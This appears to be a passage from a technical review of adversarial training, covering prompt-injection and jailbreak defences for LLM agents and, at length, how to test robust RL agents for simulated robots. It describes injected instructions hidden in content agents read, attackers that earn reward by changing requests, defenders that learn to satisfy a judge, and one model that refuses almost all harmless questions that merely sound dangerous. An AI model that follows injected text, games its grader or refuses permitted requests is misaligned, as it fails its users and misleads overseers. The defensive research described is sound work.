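For agents that read emails, files and web pages, the main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. One training episode may contain many tool calls, so it takes longer than a single answer. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together on such tasks and compares this with a version that uses less compute, in which the attacker first learns from examples and is then frozen while the defender trains. The frozen attacker needs no more updates but still generates new attacks, so the defender isn't limited to a fixed list.

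*ToolHazard* (2026) replaces the learning attacker with prepared environments that contain injected instructions. It uses 329 samples for reinforcement learning and 711 for supervised training. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it followed the injected instruction, and the reward is the first result minus the second. The attacks can't adapt to the agent, but the checks are fast and don't depend on a judge model.

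There is some evidence that adversarial training can protect against adaptive injections. *SecPO* (2026) combines it with a new training objective. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time on the resulting model, compared with 94.0% on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model trained on simulated attacks. The new objective may account for part of this difference.

A trained attacker can also be dangerous. *CoER* (2026), another co-training method for tool-using agents, warns in its ethics statement that its attacker can generate harmful material and that releasing the model or its attacks requires safeguards. An attack policy that makes a simulated robot fall doesn't need these safeguards.

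### No distance budget, and a judge that can be wrong

The robot defences that bound the policy's output assume the attacker's changes stay within ε. In Go the attacker may play any legal move, and in a conversation it may write any text. Two requests can share most of their words but have opposite meanings, so a limit on the number of changed words would not separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Convex relaxation and the SA regulariser therefore have no direct equivalent for the text itself.

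Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its words, so the size of a disturbance can be measured again. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 14% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against a Llama model trained this way, compared with 19% against the model trained by self-play with conversation examples. But the latent-trained model answered only 0.4% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the self-play model answered 95%. Loose bounds can make a robot over-cautious in much the same way.

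If no budget limits the attacker, something else must keep its task meaningful. The rules of Go do this for KataGo's opponents. Self-RedTeam relies on a reward for preserving the original request and on the judge that assigns it. When the attacker trained alone against a fixed model, only about 60% of its rewrites stayed faithful to the original request, so part of its apparent success came from changing the request.

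The judge also adds computation and affects what the results mean. In the robot tasks, the reward is a short calculation from the simulator's state, while here a model about as large as the agent has to read every exchange. If the judge scores an answer wrongly, the attacker can earn reward for a failed attack, and the defender can learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training one model with a different judge. That model did better than the one trained with the original judge on 8 of 11 safety measures, even though the original judge scored some of the tests.

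## Testing whether a cheaper method kept the robustness

Even a defence trained without a learned attacker can only be tested properly against one, because weak attackers make any agent look robust. Andam and colleagues tested each defence against 2,328 learned attackers, while they describe 30 to 200 as typical of earlier work.

### The procedure

1. Fix the threat model before training starts. Write down what the attacker may change, the budget ε, the version of the task, and what the attacker knows about the agent. On the robot tasks ε applies to normalised observations, so save the mean and variance that the agent trained with. With other statistics, the same ε allows a different physical disturbance.
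2. Freeze the finished agent and train new attackers against it. The agent has already learned to resist the attacker from its own training. Include the cheap gradient attacks too, since PGD through the critic did the most damage in several tests of SAC agents.
3. Tune the attackers for this agent, with an equally wide search for every agent in the comparison.
4. Repeat with different random seeds for the agent's training, the attacker's training and the test episodes. An engineer who will deploy one particular agent can test that agent alone, but a claim about a training method needs several agents.
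5. Report the lowest return next to the natural return.

The table shows how Andam and colleagues ran the search. The attackers differed in learning rate and in settings such as the entropy bonus or smoothness penalty.

| Attack | Settings | Attackers, with three seeds | Training steps per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 0.2M or 1M |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 2M |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2M |

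The three seeds could be three restarts of each attacker, or one attacker for each of the three agents trained per method. In the second case, each agent faced 776 attackers.

### Why each agent needs its own attackers

Andam and colleagues ran the 432 PA-AD settings against six defences and listed the strongest 5% (about 22 settings) for each. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 22 that share four settings would score 4/40 = 0.1. The measured similarities were low, so the settings that break one defence are mostly poor choices against another. Researchers who test their own agent with attacker settings tuned on a rival's agent will probably overestimate its robustness.

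The algorithm that trains the attacker matters as well. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with both PPO and SAC. These are the returns of their PPO agents with the SA regulariser:

| Task | SA-RL, trained with PPO | SA-RL, trained with SAC | PA-AD, trained with PPO | PA-AD, trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,528 | 3,686 | 2,188 | 3,278 |
| Walker2d | 4,101 | 293 | 3,967 | 281 |

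Without the SAC attackers, the test would have measured a worst return of 3,967 for the Walker2d agent instead of 281. On Hopper, a test with only SAC attackers would have missed the most damaging attacks.

A small search can easily miss a rare successful attack. Only one of 216 settings for the SA-RL attacker did serious damage to Sun and colleagues' ordinary Walker2d agent. A random sample of 30 of those settings would have had a 14% chance of including it, and a sample of 100 would have had a 46% chance.

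Random search can still be a reasonable way to save compute. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings for Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA agents. No search found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the larger searches came closer. If one attacker in the top 5% is enough, 14 independent draws find one about half the time and 56 find one 94% of the time. The experiment covered only one attack and one defence, so it is weak evidence about others.

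### Minimum return and CVaR

Suppose two agents each face 100 attackers. Five attackers defeat agent A completely and the other 95 hardly affect it, while all 100 do moderate damage to agent B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Return under 95 of the attackers | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Return under the other five | 0 | 4,000 |
| Mean | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Median | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
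| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4,000 |

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the agent's average return against the most damaging fraction α of attackers. The mean and median favour agent A because most of its attackers failed to learn anything useful, which is weak evidence that the agent is robust. Andam and colleagues found a real case of this among five agents that each faced 432 PA-AD attackers. Both the mean and the median ranked an agent with catastrophic failures first, ahead of one that had none.

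The right α depends on the expected threat. On Walker2d, Advis had a higher CVaR than the SA regulariser for α up to 0.02, which covers about the worst 47 of the 2,328 attackers, and a lower CVaR for larger α. A faulty sensor doesn't search for the most harmful settings, so an average over more attackers may describe it better. A person with a copy of the agent can try thousands of attackers and keep the most harmful one, so the minimum is the relevant figure in that case.

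CVaR also depends on the choice of attackers. If 100 useless attackers are added to the test of agent A, the worst 5% becomes ten attackers, five of which do no harm. CVaR at 0.05 then rises from 0 to 2,500, although the agent has not changed. Adding attackers can't raise the minimum, but a larger search tends to lower it, so minimums from 100 and 2,328 attackers are not directly comparable.

Noise also lowers the minimum. If 100 equally strong attackers each play 20 episodes, and returns have a standard deviation of 1,000, the lowest of the 100 averages is typically about 560 below the true value. With 2,328 attackers and 1,000 episodes each, as in Andam and colleagues' tests, the error shrinks to about 110. Running the attacker with the lowest average again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

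For each attack they report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes before averaging. If the robot falls at once in 20% of episodes under an attack and earns 4,000 in the rest, the interquartile mean is still 4,000, while the plain average is 3,200. The interquartile mean also leaves out rare successes. WocaR-RL's worst result on Walker2d was 185 with a standard deviation of 1,907, which would fit a robot that falls early in most episodes and finishes about one in eight. Its plain average would then be around 900.

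### What a thorough test costs

Andam and colleagues report that attacking all six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or 1,382 per method. A CPU-hour normally means one processor core working for an hour. The total excludes the search for each defence's settings and the additional attacks that helped choose among them.

Training times, by contrast, are given in elapsed hours. On HalfCheetah, training all six methods once takes about 15 hours, and training each three times takes 45. The test used about 184 times as much processor time as the training if each training run kept one core busy, or about 23 times as much if each used eight. The attackers can run in parallel, so a machine with 64 cores could finish testing one method in about 22 hours.

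The CPU-hour total may be too low. It averages 36 minutes per attacker, including the test episodes, but ordinary PPO took 1.18 hours to train for 2 million steps, the number an SA-RL or PA-AD attacker needs. The attackers may have trained with faster settings, or the total may cover fewer runs.

The number of environment steps doesn't depend on how many cores are used. Training the attackers to test one method takes about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 700 times the 6 million needed to train three agents without co-training. A physical robot taking 20 actions a second would need more than six years to complete those 4.2 billion steps. Anyone who chooses a defence that trains without an attacker, in order to reduce the number of steps run on a real robot, therefore still needs a simulator for the test or must accept a much smaller test.

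In a fast simulator, the choice of training method hardly changes the total compute for training and testing. Advis saved 1.7 hours per run over ATLA, or about five hours for three agents, while testing took more than a thousand CPU-hours. Faster training matters more to someone who trains hundreds of agents to find good settings and tests only the best few. Testing with 60 random settings for each of the three attacks would take roughly 110 CPU-hours at the same average time per setting.

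### Three rankings of the same four methods

The table gives the worst return on HalfCheetah in three papers, all at ε = 0.15 and all for agents based on PPO.

| Method | Liang and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regulariser | 2,512 | 2,839 | 3,796 |
| ATLA | 2,576 | 3,504 | 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,840 | 3,235 | 1,934 |
| WocaR-RL | 4,269 | 1,566 | −89 |

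WocaR-RL ranks first in its developers' paper and last in the other two. The SA regulariser goes from last to first. PA-ATLA ranks second in all three, though its score halves between the first column and the last.

Several conditions changed at once:

| | Liang and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (LSTM) | all but the SA regulariser | where the code offered it, but not WocaR-RL | none |
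| Steps: SA regulariser, WocaR-RL | 2M, 2M | 5M, 2M | 2M, 2M |
| Steps: ATLA methods | 5M for the agent | 10M for both learners | 2M for each learner |
| SA regulariser added to the ATLA methods | yes | yes | no |
| Code | built on the ATLA code | original developers' | rewritten |
| Learned attackers | 100 SA-RL, 100 PA-AD, 30 Robust Sarsa | Robust Sarsa; SA-RL and PA-AD with both PPO and SAC | 2,328 |
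| Episodes per attack | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

ATLA probably scored low in the last column partly because it used a plain network without the regulariser and partly because its run was shorter. In the earlier HalfCheetah tests, though, neither change alone took ATLA's worst return below 1,856. The larger set of attackers, the newer version of the task and the rewritten code could account for the rest of the drop.

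The SA regulariser's rise is easier to interpret. Apart from noise, testing against more attackers can't raise the minimum return, so Andam and colleagues must have trained a better agent. Its natural return was also higher, at 4,903 compared with 3,632. Memory doesn't explain the improvement, because the agent in the last column had none, although Nakanishi and colleagues think it made their own version more robust than earlier ones. Better settings or corrected code may have helped.

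WocaR-RL trained for 2 million steps in every case, so training length doesn't explain its fall. It had memory only in the first column, which may explain part of the fall, but results on the other tasks make this less convincing as a full explanation.

| Worst return | Hopper, Nakanishi and colleagues | Hopper, Andam and colleagues | Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues | Walker2d, Andam and colleagues | Ant, Nakanishi and colleagues |
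|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA regulariser | 1,528 | 1,129 | 281 | 401 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 1,806 | 869 | 2,359 | 222 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 615 | 1,625 | 1,624 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,575 | 596 | 3,791 | 185 | −637 |

On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues got 3,791 from WocaR-RL without memory, higher than the 2,722 its developers reported with memory. On Ant, the same method did worse than PPO without defence (−404).

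### Problems in the code

Andam and colleagues found that much of the field's software derives from one codebase. The WocaR-RL code extends the ATLA code, which extends the code for the SA regulariser, so mistakes carry over, such as the faulty noise in the regulariser's gradient search. Often a single file contains several methods as well as the attacks, which makes it hard to see what a given method does.

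Two of their findings concern WocaR-RL's released code. It omits the state weights, which are meant to make the agent most stable where a mistake does the most harm. It also fixes ε at 0.01 on every task when calculating the actions an attacker could cause. The real attacker may use 0.15 on HalfCheetah, so the worst-attack critic learns to predict the effect of a much weaker attack.

Nakanishi and colleagues ran the released code, so their WocaR-RL agents probably had both faults. Andam and colleagues wrote their own implementation and raised ε gradually to the full budget, but they appear to have left out the SA regulariser that normally accompanies the critic, in order to test each idea alone. The name WocaR-RL therefore probably refers to different algorithms in the three papers.

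They changed the co-training methods too. The original ATLA code attacks the agent at the full ε from the start. The new version raises ε gradually when training the agent but always trains the attacker at the full ε. They consider this change important for the agent to converge. The original PA-ATLA code computes its perturbations with a formula recommended for games with a few discrete actions, and the new version uses the one for continuous actions.

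Older saved agents also load only in the code that produced them, which makes it hard for anyone else to attack the exact agent behind a published score. The new library, advrl, stores the network weights, the observation statistics and the return from every test episode.

### The case against each study

All three groups were introducing a method of their own, and each comparison has features that could favour it.

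Liang and colleagues say they reproduced the ATLA and PA-ATLA results, but the HalfCheetah returns they report for these methods under SA-RL and PA-AD attacks match Sun and colleagues' earlier published figures to the last digit. If they copied the numbers, ATLA and PA-ATLA faced a different set of attackers from WocaR-RL. They did train 100 attackers of each reinforcement learning type and search for strong settings for each agent. Out of 30 agents, they reported one with medium performance, which guards against reporting a lucky run.

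Nakanishi and colleagues gave memory to most PPO methods but not to WocaR-RL, and tested each agent for only 20 episodes per attack. But their main claim is about SAC agents, so they had less reason to favour one PPO method over another, and their PPO comparison may be the least biased of the three.

Andam and colleagues reimplemented every rival method and chose the final settings using the same attackers that produced the reported scores. The best-scoring of many candidates tends to look better than it is, and Advis had far more candidates than the SA regulariser. On HalfCheetah, Advis's worst return of 4,111 was only 83 points above RADIAL's, with standard deviations of 729 and 533, so that lead could easily come from the selection.

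Their limit of 2 million steps per learner may also be too short for co-training. The results of the two more recent studies are consistent with this. ATLA was more robust than the SA regulariser on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with 10 million steps in total, but less robust on all three with 2 million for each learner. The agents in the longer runs also had memory and, on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the added regulariser, so training length is not the only possible reason for the difference. On Walker2d, neither ATLA agent had the regulariser, so length and memory are the likelier explanations there.

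In tests on Ant by Nakanishi and colleagues, the two methods that co-train an attacker used twice as many steps as PPO with the SA regulariser and were less robust. PPO with the SA regulariser had a worst return of 3,196 after 10 million steps, compared with 2,408 for ATLA and 2,700 for PA-ATLA after 20 million. The standard deviations between episodes were about 80 to 130, so noise in the test episodes doesn't explain the gap, but variation between training runs might.

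### The price in natural return

A method can raise the worst return by giving up ordinary performance. Andam and colleagues report the largest losses of this kind for Advis on Hopper and Walker2d.

| Task | Advis: no attack | Worst | SA regulariser: no attack | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 2,155 | 6,129 | 401 |

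On Hopper, Advis loses 955 points without an attack and gains 441 under the strongest one. If each episode has either no attack or the strongest one, Advis earns a higher average return only when more than 68% of episodes are attacked. On Walker2d the threshold is 46%. If a robot's falls cause expensive damage, the return may not reflect the full harm, and Advis could be the better choice at much lower attack rates. On HalfCheetah the loss is too small to matter much either way.

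### Attacks outside the threat model

An agent can pass all these tests and still fail against a different kind of disturbance, as Korkmaz showed by testing agents on rotated game images.

Changing the perturbation budget ε is a milder departure from the training conditions. Andam and colleagues attacked their agents with Robust Sarsa at several values of ε, including some above the training budget.

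| Agent | Hopper, ε = 0.075 (trained) | Hopper, ε = 0.1 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 (trained) | Walker2d, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 1,613 | 1,116 | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 |
| SA regulariser | 1,363 | 1,079 | 803 | 410 | 107 |
| RADIAL | 859 | 820 | 543 | 542 | 476 |

Advis stays ahead, but its return under attack on Walker2d falls by 71% when the attack budget ε doubles. On Hopper, increasing the budget by a third cuts its lead over the SA regulariser from 250 points to 37. An engineer who isn't sure how large the real disturbance will be should measure the return over a range of ε and look for where it collapses.

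Some attacks can't be measured on that scale. Liang and colleagues mention patch attacks, in which a sticker or similar object changes a small part of the image by any amount, but leave them to future research. The Go experiments raise the same concern, since new attacks kept getting past KataGo's defences. For a deployed robot, it would be useful to extend the standard test with faults its sensors really produce, such as a constant offset, a delay or a missing reading.

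### A checklist for a claimed saving

1. Does the step count include both learners, and did the undefended baseline train for a sensible length of time?
2. Do the hours come from the same hardware, with the same batch size and number of simulator copies?
3. Does the cost include the search for settings? A method that halves each run but needs five times as many runs is more expensive.
4. Did the rival methods keep their usual network, regulariser and training length? The fairest comparison gives results both at equal steps and at each method's recommended length.
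5. Did the researchers train new attackers against every frozen agent, with equally wide searches? At least one kind of attacker should be new to the agent.
6. Does the comparison use the lowest return or CVaR, with the same attackers for every agent and enough episodes to limit noise?
7. How much natural return did the agent lose?
8. Do several training runs support the result, and can outsiders download the agents and attack them?
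9. Does the agent keep most of its return somewhat beyond the training budget, and under the faults expected in use?
10. Does the method save the resource that is actually scarce, whether that is environment steps or computation?
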